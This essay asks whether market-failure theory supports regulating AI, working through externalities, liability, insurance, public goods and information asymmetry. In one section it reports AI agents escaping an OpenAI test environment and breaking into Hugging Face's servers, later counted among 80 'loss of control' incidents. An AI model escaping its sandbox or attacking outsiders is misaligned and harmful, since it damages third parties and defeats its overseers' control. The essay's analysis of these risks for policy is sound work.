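# Market failure as an argument for regulating AI

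## What market failure means and how it became a mental model

A market failure is a situation in which some people could be made better off without making anyone else worse off, but voluntary exchange does not bring this about. Economists use the idea to identify cases where decisions that make sense for each person produce a bad result for the group. It has become a standard justification for regulation, and many people who want rules for artificial intelligence rely on it. Roughly, they argue that AI developers keep the profits from a risky system while other people bear part of the damage, so developers will take more risk than society as a whole would choose.

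Economists say a market fails when it falls short of a demanding standard called Pareto efficiency, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In theory, competitive markets meet this standard under ideal conditions: no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices, everyone knows what they are trading, a market exists for everything people care about, and no trade affects anyone outside it. The economist David Colander explains why in *Framing the Economic Policy Debate*. People trade voluntarily because they expect to be better off, so once they have made every such trade, there is nothing left to gain. Prices help by leading people to respond to conditions they may know nothing about. In an example from CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a drought on the American Great Plains raises the price of bread, and a shopper who is unaware of the drought buys potatoes instead.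 Markets can fail when prices leave out some of the costs or benefits of a trade.

No real market fully meets these conditions, so a determined critic can find some failure almost anywhere. Efficiency also doesn't measure fairness. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient if helping anyone else would make that family worse off.

Francis Bator, an economist at MIT, named the idea in a 1958 article, "The Anatomy of Market Failure". Marciano and Medema (2015), in *Market Failure in Context*, found very few earlier uses of the phrase, none of them in economics. Bator used it to mean that a "more or less idealized system" of markets and prices fails to sustain worthwhile activities or stop harmful ones. His test was whether the outcome was Pareto efficient. The worry that markets fail is far older (Marciano and Medema trace it back to Plato), but Bator's version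 was about a model and mentioned real cases only occasionally. He also wrote, in a passage that Colander quotes, that market efficiency is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for preferring markets to other arrangements.

### Four kinds of failure

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision and that the price does not reflect. Second-hand smoke is a common example. CORE Econ gives a more serious one, the pesticide chlordecone, which banana planters in Guadeloupe and Martinique used against weevils. Rain washed it into rivers and down to the coast, where it ruined fisheries and made people ill. The planters did not pay for this harm, so the pesticide was cheap for them.

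A street lamp is a public good because one person can use its light without leaving less for others, and nobody can stop non-payers from using it. Econlib's *Market Failures, Public Goods, and Externalities* gives national defence as a larger example. Suppose the lamp costs 100 and is worth 5 to each of 40 households, or 200 in total. No household will pay 100 for something worth 5 to it, and each would rather the others paid. Free riding means enjoying a good that others pay for without contributing. The conditions listed in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* fit the lamp well: what each household gets depends mostly on what the others contribute, contributing costs it more than it gets back, and its choice has little effect on what the others do.

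Information asymmetry means that one side of a transaction knows more than the other about what they are trading. The usual example is George Akerlof's used-car market, which John Cassidy retells in *How Markets Fail* (described in Shortform's *PDF Summary* of that book). Sellers know whether their cars are sound, but buyers cannot tell, so buyers offer the price of an average car and owners of good cars keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and offers drop again. As a result, many sales that both sides would have welcomed never happen.

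In a coordination problem, each party makes its best choice given what it expects the others to do, but all of them would prefer another available outcome to the result. Suppose four friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally, and each can add a dish that costs 20 and is worth 8 to the person eating it. Ordering the dish adds only 5 to that person's share, so all four order it, and each ends up paying 20 for something worth 8.

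The categories overlap. A household that free rides on the street lamp also withholds a benefit from its neighbours, which is an externality. Bator complained in 1958 that this overlap made the literature confusing, and he sorted the whole field into three types of externality, one of which included monopoly. Someone using the labels to argue about policy mostly needs to say what the price leaves out and who bears it.

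### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory gains 10 by running a noisy machine at night, and the noise costs its neighbours 15. The factory considers only its own gain and runs the machine, so the group as a whole loses 5. This is a failure in the strict sense because another arrangement would leave everyone better off. If the neighbours paid the factory 12 to stop, the factory would be 2 better off than with the machine running, and the neighbours would be 3 better off.

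The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes for such cases. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity does to outsiders, which is 15 here. The factory gains only 10 from the machine, so it switches the machine off. If the machine were worth 20 to the factory, it would pay the tax and keep the machine running, and the group would come out 5 ahead. The official who sets the tax needs to know only the harm, not the factory's gain, but the harm can be hard to estimate. If she puts it at 8, the factory runs the machine even though the harm exceeds the gain. Economists count the result of a correctly set tax as efficient whether or not the neighbours, who have no claim on the revenue, receive any of it.

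Ronald Coase saw another solution. If the parties can bargain easily, they will find the better deal themselves, whoever holds the legal right at the start. An article from the Cato Institute (2021) illustrates this with a paper mill and a resort hotel downstream, which can negotiate directly. In the factory's case, if the law allows the noise, the neighbours will pay the factory between 10 and 15 to stop the machine. If the law entitles the neighbours to quiet, the factory would have to offer at least 15 for permission and has only 10 to gain, so the machine stays off. The noise ends under either rule, but if the neighbours agree to pay 12, they are 12 poorer under the first.

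All this depends on transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding the parties to a bargain, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. A bargain here can add at most 5, the gap between 15 and 10. Suppose 150 households live around the factory and each loses 0.1. If finding them, collecting the money and enforcing the deal costs 6, nobody will arrange it. Even if transaction costs were lower, each household would have a reason to let the others pay.

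| Arrangement | Machine | Factory | Neighbours | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, no bargain | runs | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Pigouvian tax of 15 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise lawful, cheap bargaining, price 12 | off | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| Neighbours entitled to quiet | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise lawful, bargaining costs 6 | runs | +10 | −15 | −5 |

Once bargaining is expensive, the starting rule matters a great deal. A right to quiet gives the efficient result here, but it would give an inefficient one if the machine were worth 20, because the factory could not afford to negotiate with 150 households for permission. The usual textbook lesson, as Econlib's *Why I am Skeptical of Market Failure Corrections* summarises it, is that low transaction costs make a public remedy unnecessary, while high ones mean that government can and should step in. But high transaction costs alone don't show that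 government should step in, because officials have costs and incentives of their own. Colander points out that in the idealised model that defines the benchmark, transaction costs are zero, so people would bargain every externality away. To explain why externalities persist, an economist has to add something the model leaves out.

### What the standard leaves out

Many serious harms are not market failures. Suppose a new program produces passable translations, and translators' hourly rate falls from 30 to 20. A translator who keeps working loses 10 an hour, and her client saves the same amount. Another leaves for a job that pays 25 and loses 5 an hour, while the client who replaced him with the program saves 10. Economists call this a pecuniary effect, one that reaches people only through prices, and the standard theory treats it as a transfer. The factory's noise is different because nobody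 receives the 15 that the neighbours lose. (The same logic can also work against subsidies. An Econlib article argues that the higher productivity of educated workers is not an external benefit, because employers already pay for it in wages.) The translators may still be badly off, but the theory implies that after the price has fallen, no remaining exchange would help them without making someone else worse off.

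Incomplete markets are an exception. A trainee translator cannot buy insurance against a collapse in translation rates over the next twenty years. If she could, both she and the clients who would gain from a collapse might prefer to agree beforehand that they will compensate her if it happens and she will pay them a premium if it does not. Without that market, a fall in wages both redistributes money and leaves people bearing a risk they would have paid to avoid. A policy that shared the risk better could in principle improve everyone's prospects. This efficiency argument about automation depends on the missing insurance, so the remedy it suggests first is income insurance. A case for slowing the technology itself would need further support, such as evidence that nobody, including governments, can provide that insurance.

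Fairness gives a separate reason to act, though some economists also classify unfairness as market failure. Marciano and Medema describe a modern division in which markets can fail at stability, distribution or allocation, and only allocation corresponds to Bator's question. A well-known policy textbook by David Weimer and Aidan Vining, quoted in a Cato Institute article on the history of the concept, also counts an unfair distribution of society's goods as a market failure. This wider usage is legitimate, but it lets a speaker present a judgement about justice as if an efficiency theorem supported it. It is clearer to reserve "market failure" for unrealised gains and to argue about fairness openly.

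Rights and health are also separate grounds for regulation. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, the United States Congress told regulators to limit pollution to what is "requisite to protect the public health". The LPE Project, which publishes on law and political economy, stresses that this is a different target from the efficient level of pollution. Madison Condon's *The Chicago School's Coasean Incoherence* discusses Alyssa Battistoni's charge that the concept of an externality lost its moral content between Pigou and Coase. Pigou assumed that pollution was bad and that its victims went uncompensated. Coase treated the noise and the quiet as competing uses of the same air. Anyone who thinks the neighbours have a right to sleep will find that right missing from Coase's treatment, and changing the 10 and the 15 would not restore it.

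On 13 July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released "We Must Act Now", a statement about AI with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). In three short paragraphs, the signatories write that AI may transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The only risk they name is "large-scale job displacement". They call for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

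Nothing in those paragraphs identifies a market failure in the strict sense. Displacement that works through wages is a pecuniary effect. The organisers' reasons in the accompanying release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), mostly concern speed and distribution: Korinek said that steam and electricity gave societies decades to adapt and AI may give them a few years, and Agrawal warned that AI could severely concentrate wealth. These may be excellent reasons to act, and the speed argument could become an efficiency argument if someone specified what insurance the market fails to provide. Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the text, wants AI redirected because he thinks the industry's current aims will displace people from meaningful work. He might argue that such work has a value to families and towns that no wage reflects. That would be an externality, but he would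 have to show that the value exists. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges AI safety researchers to put the future of work first, similarly appeals to shared prosperity but also calls for royalties for creative workers whose copyrighted work developers have exploited, which is an argument about rights.

The public dispute over the statement was largely about other things. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they knew what they were doing. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, rejected the last clause as "upstream governance" and proposed a version that dropped the steering and had leaders build the capacity to respond quickly. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, argued that inventors cannot know in advance whether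 a technology will replace workers or complement them, and that employment rates for Americans in their early twenties and in prime working age were about the same as before ChatGPT. A month later the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but an AI employment gap for young workers that had widened to 19%. The measurements are also in dispute. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, describes an analysis by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who found that five measures of a job's "exposure" to AI differ most on the jobs that people most want to flag.

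With better data, governments would know how much help workers need, but even a very large transfer is not a market failure. Smith's one exception to his case for waiting is security, where he thinks AI poses a very severe threat that governments must act on. A cyberattack on a bystander is much more like the factory's noise than the translator's pay.

### From economics to a general toolbox

Most people who now use the idea learned it from sources other than Bator. It spread partly through the fashion for "mental models", concepts borrowed from one discipline and applied to whatever problem is at hand. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, published a list of them in 2016, *Mental Models I Find Repeatedly Useful*. A speech by the investor Charlie Munger had prompted him to start collecting them. By his count, the list had 186 models, each graded by how often it comes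 up. He advised readers with a problem to go through the relevant sections and see whether any model might apply.

One section, headed "Market Failure", contains information asymmetry, externalities (with free riding and Coase's theorem as related entries), deadweight loss, and the contrast between social and market norms, though few economists would put the last of these there. Under the next heading, "Political Failure", Weinberg put regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, along with the chilling effect of legal threats and two results about voting systems. Readers therefore see how public remedies go wrong right after they see how markets do, which is more balanced than many policy arguments. However, Pareto efficiency, the benchmark for market failure, is far away under "Modeling", and the "Market Failure" heading has no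 definition of its own.

Weinberg and Lauren McCann expanded the list into a book, *Super Thinking* (2019), with more than three hundred models. Its second chapter, *Anything That Can Go Wrong, Will*, starts with harm that nobody intends. Families in 1630s Boston grazed cows on common land, and each extra cow helped its owner but wore out the pasture for everyone. In 1646 the town limited the number of cows to seventy. Weinberg and McCann find the same pattern in spam, antibiotic resistance and shared restaurant bills. They define externalities as consequences that affect a party "without its consent, imposed from an external source" (quoted in Sloww's *30 Mental Models from Super Thinking by Gabriel Weinberg & Lauren McCann*). They describe internalising as an attempt to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Both the Boston story and the account of externalities present a remedy along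 with the problem.

People who worry about AI use similar concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, assembled a "toolbox of reusable concepts" to explain why whole systems perform badly. It contains three concepts: decision-makers who do not benefit from deciding well, asymmetric information, and stable patterns of behaviour that are worse for everyone than another stable pattern. The last two are also on the economists' list, and Yudkowsky applies all three to civilisation at large.

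Penguin's web page for *Super Thinking* describes mental models as "decision-making tools that guide our perception of the world". Colander calls market failure a policy frame, the simplified model that structures what laypeople believe economics implies about policy. In Colander's account, the frame spread after the 1940s because it suited the mathematics that economists were then adopting and was easy to teach, not because anyone chose it for its merits as a guide to policy. Economists of Bator's generation knew the caveats, but the textbooks left most of them out.

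People who use this frame look for third parties affected by a trade and propose a government measure to bring private costs into line with social ones, usually assuming that the measure itself costs nothing. They overlook other problems, such as what Colander calls failures of market outcomes, where a market works as the theory requires but still damages something people value that is not a commodity, such as their country's political stability. People with different politics can use the frame. Economists in the tradition of Coase and George Stigler started from the same costless model and concluded that externalities hardly exist, because private parties will settle them. Colander reports that textbooks now often add government failure and present policy as a choice of the least bad option. That comparison is fairer, but it still leaves out the translator whose rate has fallen by a third.

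## Harm to outsiders: the argument from externalities

An AI system that breaks into a stranger's computers creates an externality, unlike one that only lowers a translator's pay. Many people who want rules for AI start from harm like the break-in. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI can seriously harm people who are neither its makers nor its customers.
2. The makers do not bear the cost of that harm.
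3. So they take too little care.
4. Existing law does not close the gap.
5. So a new rule is needed.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023) that companies building AI do not pay for harms spread across society, so they have limited reason to install adequate safeguards. He was most concerned with rare and very large harms, which he thought regulators were also neglecting. Even if developers take too little care without a new rule, whether the rule would help depends on how well governments make and enforce rules.

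### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The intrusion harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, while OpenAI kept whatever it learned. The two companies could not have bargained over the risk in advance, as Coase's mill and hotel might, because Hugging Face had no way of knowing that it needed to.

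California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he alleges the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Guardian report, adds that he is also seeking civil penalties. Penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses. As with a Pigouvian tax, who receives the money matters little for deterrence. The size of the payment matters more, and a company's profits or a statutory penalty will not necessarily be close to the harm it did.

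Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and counts it among 80 known incidents of "loss of control". The Guardian's report does not identify the other incidents. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem facing "every major AI lab", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That reply may help OpenAI in court, but it does not weaken the economic argument, because if every lab has the problem, outsiders are exposed to harm from all of them.

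The break-in is good evidence that AI can harm outsiders, but OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage from an intrusion at one company. The case for special rules usually rests on much larger harms that have not happened, such as an attack on a power grid.

### When the harm is bigger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause, so liability does not fully deter it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who is wary of heavy regulation, still thinks this is a real problem. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), he wrote that markets and tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed) often do a poor job of limiting catastrophic risks. In another passage, he imagined a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion, so other people would bear most of the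 damage whatever a court decided.

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes that passage and puts numbers to it. Suppose a firm can lose at most W and has a probability p of causing harm H. Its incentive to prevent the harm is p × min(W, H), where min(W, H) is the smaller of the two amounts, while society's incentive is p × H. Baker sets p at 1 in 10,000 and assumes that a firm worth $800 billion is ruined once it loses $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill. The firm's incentive is then $40 million, and society's is $500 million.

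A richer firm has more to lose. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. If it could lose all of that, its incentive would be $175 million, or $87.5 million under Baker's assumption that half is enough to ruin it. The firm's share of the proper incentive is W/H, which is 8% in Baker's example and 35% if Anthropic could lose its full value. This share does not depend on p, so people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree about how far liability falls short as a deterrent.

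A firm with 8% of the proper incentive may spend more than 8% of the proper amount. The first safety measures usually achieve the most, so even a firm with a weak incentive will fund some of them. Baker models this with figures that imply risk falls tenfold for each $20 million spent. The table applies the same rate to the richer firm.

| | Most it can lose | Incentive to prevent harm | Best spending on safety | Expected harm that remains |
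|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's firm | $400 billion | $40 million | $13.3 million | $109 million |
| Richer firm | $1.75 trillion | $175 million | $26.1 million | $25 million |
| Society | $5 trillion | $500 million | $35.2 million | $8.7 million |

Baker gives $122 million for the harm that remains in the first case, but his other figures imply $109 million. The firm in his example spends more than a third of what society would want, yet it leaves over twelve times as much expected harm as the full amount would. Both spending figures are small for companies of this size. If safety were this cheap, a firm might buy all of it out of ordinary caution, so the practical importance of the gap depends on how much safety costs.

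Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (2017) that people take less care over rare disasters than over steady losses that kill as many people on average. One reason is limited liability, since a firm pays for many small accidents in full but for only part of a huge one. Another is that common estimation methods tend to underestimate small probabilities. If the risk in Baker's example is 1 in 10,000 each year, a manager who ignores it for ten years has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing go wrong.

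### A model of release and testing

Developers can also take too little care even when they could afford to pay for the harm they cause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer with a finished system whose effects on outsiders nobody yet knows. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal any harm, though each extra participant raises that likelihood by less than the one before. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

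Each user gets a benefit u, which the developer captures in the price, and imposes an expected harm e on each of N households. The developer counts only its own exposure, χe, where χ is 0 if the harm does not affect the developer and 1 if the developer suffers as much as one household. The developer is therefore willing to release the system when u is at least χe. Release is good for society only when u is at least (N + χ)e.

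Suppose there are 1,000 households, and the system is worth 10 to each user. It is equally likely to be harmless or to do 0.04 of harm to every household for each person who uses it. The expected harm is then 20 per user, twice the benefit, so a test on 50 people has an expected net loss of 500. If the test settles the question, there is an even chance that the system will prove safe. A full release in the second period would then be worth 10,000, so the expected gain from testing is 5,000. Releasing the system to everybody at once would provide the same information, but at an expected net loss of 10,000.

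A developer unaffected by the harm earns 10,000 in each period by selling to everyone, so it has no reason to test for harm to outsiders. It would keep selling even after learning that each user causes 40 in harm to other people. A developer exposed to enough harm itself does test, but on too many people, because it ignores the harm the test does to others. If it is optimistic about the risks, it tests on even more people.

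In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer choose how novel its system would be, and assumed that the harms from more novel systems are more uncertain. The developer weighed the extra value of novelty against the extra risk to itself and ignored the risk to everyone else, so it built a system that was too novel. The 2026 version leaves this choice out.

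If the developer and society agree about the risks, making the developer pay for all the harm it causes solves the problem. But suppose the developer puts the chance that its system is harmful at 1 in 10, while society puts it at 1 in 2. The developer expects to pay only 4 per user for harm, so it releases the system to everyone at a price of 10. A tax collected in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, would prevent this release. But the developer would still be too confident that a test will lead to a profitable release, so it would test on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. The corrected tax is higher for optimists, so developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

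The rule that Guerreiro and colleagues find optimal avoids the problem by controlling quantities. The regulator allows immediate release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it allows a test of limited size and uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator needs only its own estimates to do this. If a release cannot be undone, test results cannot inform a later decision, so the regulator either permits or forbids the system. In the model, the rule achieves the best possible outcome, even when limited liability caps what the developer can pay.

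This strong result depends partly on the model's assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume developers are never more worried than society. If the developer is right and the regulator too fearful, the same rule blocks useful systems. The regulator in the model also has no interests of its own. Guerreiro and colleagues say liability does well when developers know much more than regulators and courts can enforce damages. In 2023 they found that approval alone was not enough, because developers would still create overly risky systems, and they favoured combining compulsory testing with liability. The newer model takes the system as given, so it does not refute that finding.

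### Uncaptured benefits, reputation and survival

AI also brings benefits that its makers do not capture. The economist William Nordhaus estimated, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. This is an average over past technologies, and AI companies may keep more or less. But if the figure is roughly right for AI, developers have too little reason to build useful systems, as well as too little reason to make them safe. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the developer captures everything its users gain.

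The usual reply is that large benefits can justify building a system without justifying carelessness. Suppose a system is worth 100 a year to society and its maker keeps 2. A precaution that costs 5 and prevents 20 of harm to outsiders is still worth taking, but the maker has no financial reason to take it. If the precaution also delays release by two months, however, society loses nearly 17 in benefits, and the total loss of almost 22 exceeds the 20 of harm prevented. The objection therefore has little force against cheap safeguards but considerable force against rules that delay systems, including the test-and-approve rule.

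Another objection is that firms care about their reputations, and they plainly do. After the break-in, OpenAI published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to its spokesperson. Guerreiro and colleagues note that in April 2026, before any harm had occurred, Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks first. They write that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a firm would do this.

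Such behaviour is evidence that developers take some care, but the argument requires only that they take too little. Reputation gives a firm a reason to avoid harm for which no court would hold it liable. But a firm can't lose more than everything it has, and W in the judgment-proof calculation already includes its reputation. Reputation also works best when customers can tell which firm was careless and mind enough to leave, and people who buy a useful model may not mind much about harm to a stranger's servers.

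In the most extreme scenarios, the developers would die along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to be careful. The model represents this by setting χ at 1. The developer then counts the harm to itself in full, but that harm is only one part in N + 1 of the total. Someone who expects to become very rich from AI might accept a small risk of dying for it, and would then impose the same risk on billions of people who did not choose it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* similarly argues that even a staunch supporter of free markets should worry about them if smarter-than-human AI poses a significant risk to human existence. Many people do not accept that the risk is significant.

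### How far existing law goes

American law already gives victims and governments ways to make AI companies pay for harm. Five months before California sued, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. None of these legal theories is new. A company that expects such suits has a reason to be careful even without a law specific to AI.

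The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability is the right basic tool. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he compares AI developers to drivers. If drivers must pay for the people they hit, they have good reason not to speed or text while driving, and to skip trips that aren't worth the risk. He doubts that current tort law gives AI companies the right incentive, but thinks it could "with some tweaks".

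The law could move from negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that strict liability leads firms to invest in precautions up to the point where a further one would cost more than it saves. Strict liability is most useful when courts would set the standard of reasonable care too low. But it cannot make a firm pay more than W, and victims would still have to trace the harm to a particular model, which may be hard.

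Courts can also make companies pay too much. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball discusses the weedkiller Roundup, which American regulators had deemed safe. Its maker, Monsanto, and Monsanto's parent company, Bayer, have still paid more than $10 billion over claims that it caused cancer. Ball finds it strange that juries routinely overrule specialists. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he grants that people who want liability to drive a "race to the top" in AI safety "have a point". These views are consistent, because tort law can punish a solvent company heavily for a doubtful harm and still do little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

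Existing law probably corrects much of the externality for harms that victims can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. It cannot do this for multi-trillion-dollar disasters, because courts cannot collect money that the company does not have.

### Punitive damages, insurance and taxes

To address the judgment-proof problem, Weil proposes collecting some of the money before the disaster. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that suggests a risk of a much larger one, courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. In Baker's example, the possible harm exceeds what the firm could pay by $4.6 trillion, or $460 million when weighted by the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident. An extra $4.6 billion in damages for that accident would supply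 the missing incentive, and the firm could pay it. The rarer the small accidents, the larger the award has to be. If their probability is below about 1 in 870, the award exceeds $400 billion, which the firm could not pay in full. The scheme also does nothing about a catastrophe that no smaller accident precedes.

Current law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. A defence of the proposal published by LawAI argues that either legislatures or state courts could change this. It admits that estimating the size of a disaster that has not happened is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but notes that other ways of governing AI face the same difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a related scheme, in which owners of AI systems would pay more the closer a near miss came to catastrophe.

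Compulsory insurance would charge the developer in advance. A policy covering a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of $1 trillion in harm should cost at least $100 million a year, and an insurer that could observe the developer's precautions would charge less for a safer system. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major ones have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. Under one alternative to Weil's scheme, the government would provide the cover for a fee. It would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, in a way that rewards honest answers. Supporters of this alternative expect less litigation and clearer signals about which risks to reduce.

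Investors could provide some of the insurance through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that each developer pay a base rate plus a surcharge that reflects its safety practices. The money would be set aside before a disaster, so a court would not have to find it afterwards. But to set the surcharge, someone would have to assess every developer against a common standard.

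A tax on expected harm has the same requirement. A flat charge of $500 million would collect society's figure in Baker's example, but a developer would owe it no matter how careful it was, so the charge would give it no reason to spend more on safety. To reward care, the tax would have to fall as the system became safer, and the tax authority would need staff who could judge how safe the system was.

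## Safety research, hidden risks and racing: the other three failures

Taxes, insurance and liability all work better when somebody can tell how dangerous an AI system is. Finding that out takes research, and the market may supply too little of it because anyone can use a published result without helping to pay for it.

### Safety research as a public good

Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs 60 to develop and, once published, is worth 15 to each of ten developers. Together they would gain 150, but no developer will spend 60 to get 15. This is a market failure in the strict sense, because if all ten contributed 6, each would be better off by 9.

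Countries face the same temptation. In a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, described human survival as a global public good. A country that spends on AI safeguards lowers the risk for every country, but only its own taxpayers pay. In his simple model, a stock of dangerous capability raises the risk of extinction and a stock of defences lowers it. Firms profit from adding to capability, while much of the gain from better defences goes to rivals and later generations, so he expects defences to lag.

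Leigh calls human extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of the people with a stake in preventing it are not yet born and cannot pay anyone to protect them. This stretches the definition, because people who pay for safety that benefits only their descendants are worse off unless they can pass on the bill through public debt. But the argument does not depend on future generations. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk can be worthwhile even if unborn people count for nothing. In Jones's baseline case, the figure is above 8%. These results depend heavily on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the spending would reduce the risk.

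Much of what developers call safety work is not a public good. A model that doesn't delete its customers' files is a better product, and customers will pay for it. A safety method that a company keeps secret isn't a public good either, because other developers can't use it. It may still benefit outsiders, such as by stopping the company's model from helping with a biological attack. But a rival that wants the same protection has to spend another 60 to rediscover a method it could have copied for free if the company had shared it.

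*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a lower risk of disaster, which everyone shares, from the resources needed to produce it. Computing power and specialist researchers are scarce, and a company can keep new knowledge to itself for a while. There is sometimes a good reason for secrecy, because safety and capability research overlap. Work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, may help people both oversee AI systems and build more powerful ones. Testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident-response procedures are easier to share safely. Because of this overlap, a government that subsidised everything labelled "safety" could end up paying for more capable models, including improvements in reliability that firms would have made anyway.

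The usual remedy for an undersupplied public good is public funding, which for safety research would require researchers to publish their results. Whether funding is enough depends on how the good is produced. Only one team has to discover a better way of proving that software behaves as intended, so it makes sense to concentrate funding on the most promising efforts. But if the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful, more research at the leading laboratories may do little, and minimum standards everywhere would help more. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a global responsibility could let the few leading developers and states escape much of their own responsibility, and that companies may do less research if they expect to have to give away the results.

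Someone may still pay for a project even when others can free ride. A country that received half of the 150 in the example would gain 75, so it would fund the project alone. AI researchers have also long published much of their work openly. The theory predicts too little safety research but not the size of the shortfall, which a government would need to know to set a budget.

### Buyers who cannot see the risk

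A worked example shows how far George Akerlof's used-car market can shrink. Suppose five cars are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000 to their owners, and buyers value each car at $500 more than its owner does, so all five should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer $6,500, which is what an average car is worth to them. The owners of the two best cars refuse. With only the three worst cars for sale, buyers cut their offer to $4,500, and the owner of the $6,000 car drops out. The next offer is $3,500, and the owner of the $4,000 car drops out too. Only the worst car sells, and four trades that would have benefited both sides never happen.

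Suppose that making an AI model safer costs its developer 4 per customer and that a customer would pay 10 for the improvement if she could verify it. If she can't, she won't pay extra, because a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one. The careful developer then can't recover the 4, and the developer and customer together lose a possible gain of 6. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares the buyer's position to that of someone trying to judge the safety of aviation software. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor strategy if the accidents might be catastrophic.

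Unlike the owner of a bad used car, who knows that it is bad, an AI developer may not know how its own model will behave. Askell and colleagues point out that companies and regulators are short of information too. A duty to disclose known risks doesn't cover risks that nobody has discovered, so somebody also has to measure them. Better information mainly protects the person who has it, so disclosure is a remedy for harm to users, but harm to outsiders needs a different one.

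Outside auditors can help when developers have reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to what its employees have. Some of the relevant information could help attackers or competitors, so METR is to examine it privately and publish its conclusions. Buyers then have to decide whether to trust the auditor, whose work they also can't easily judge.

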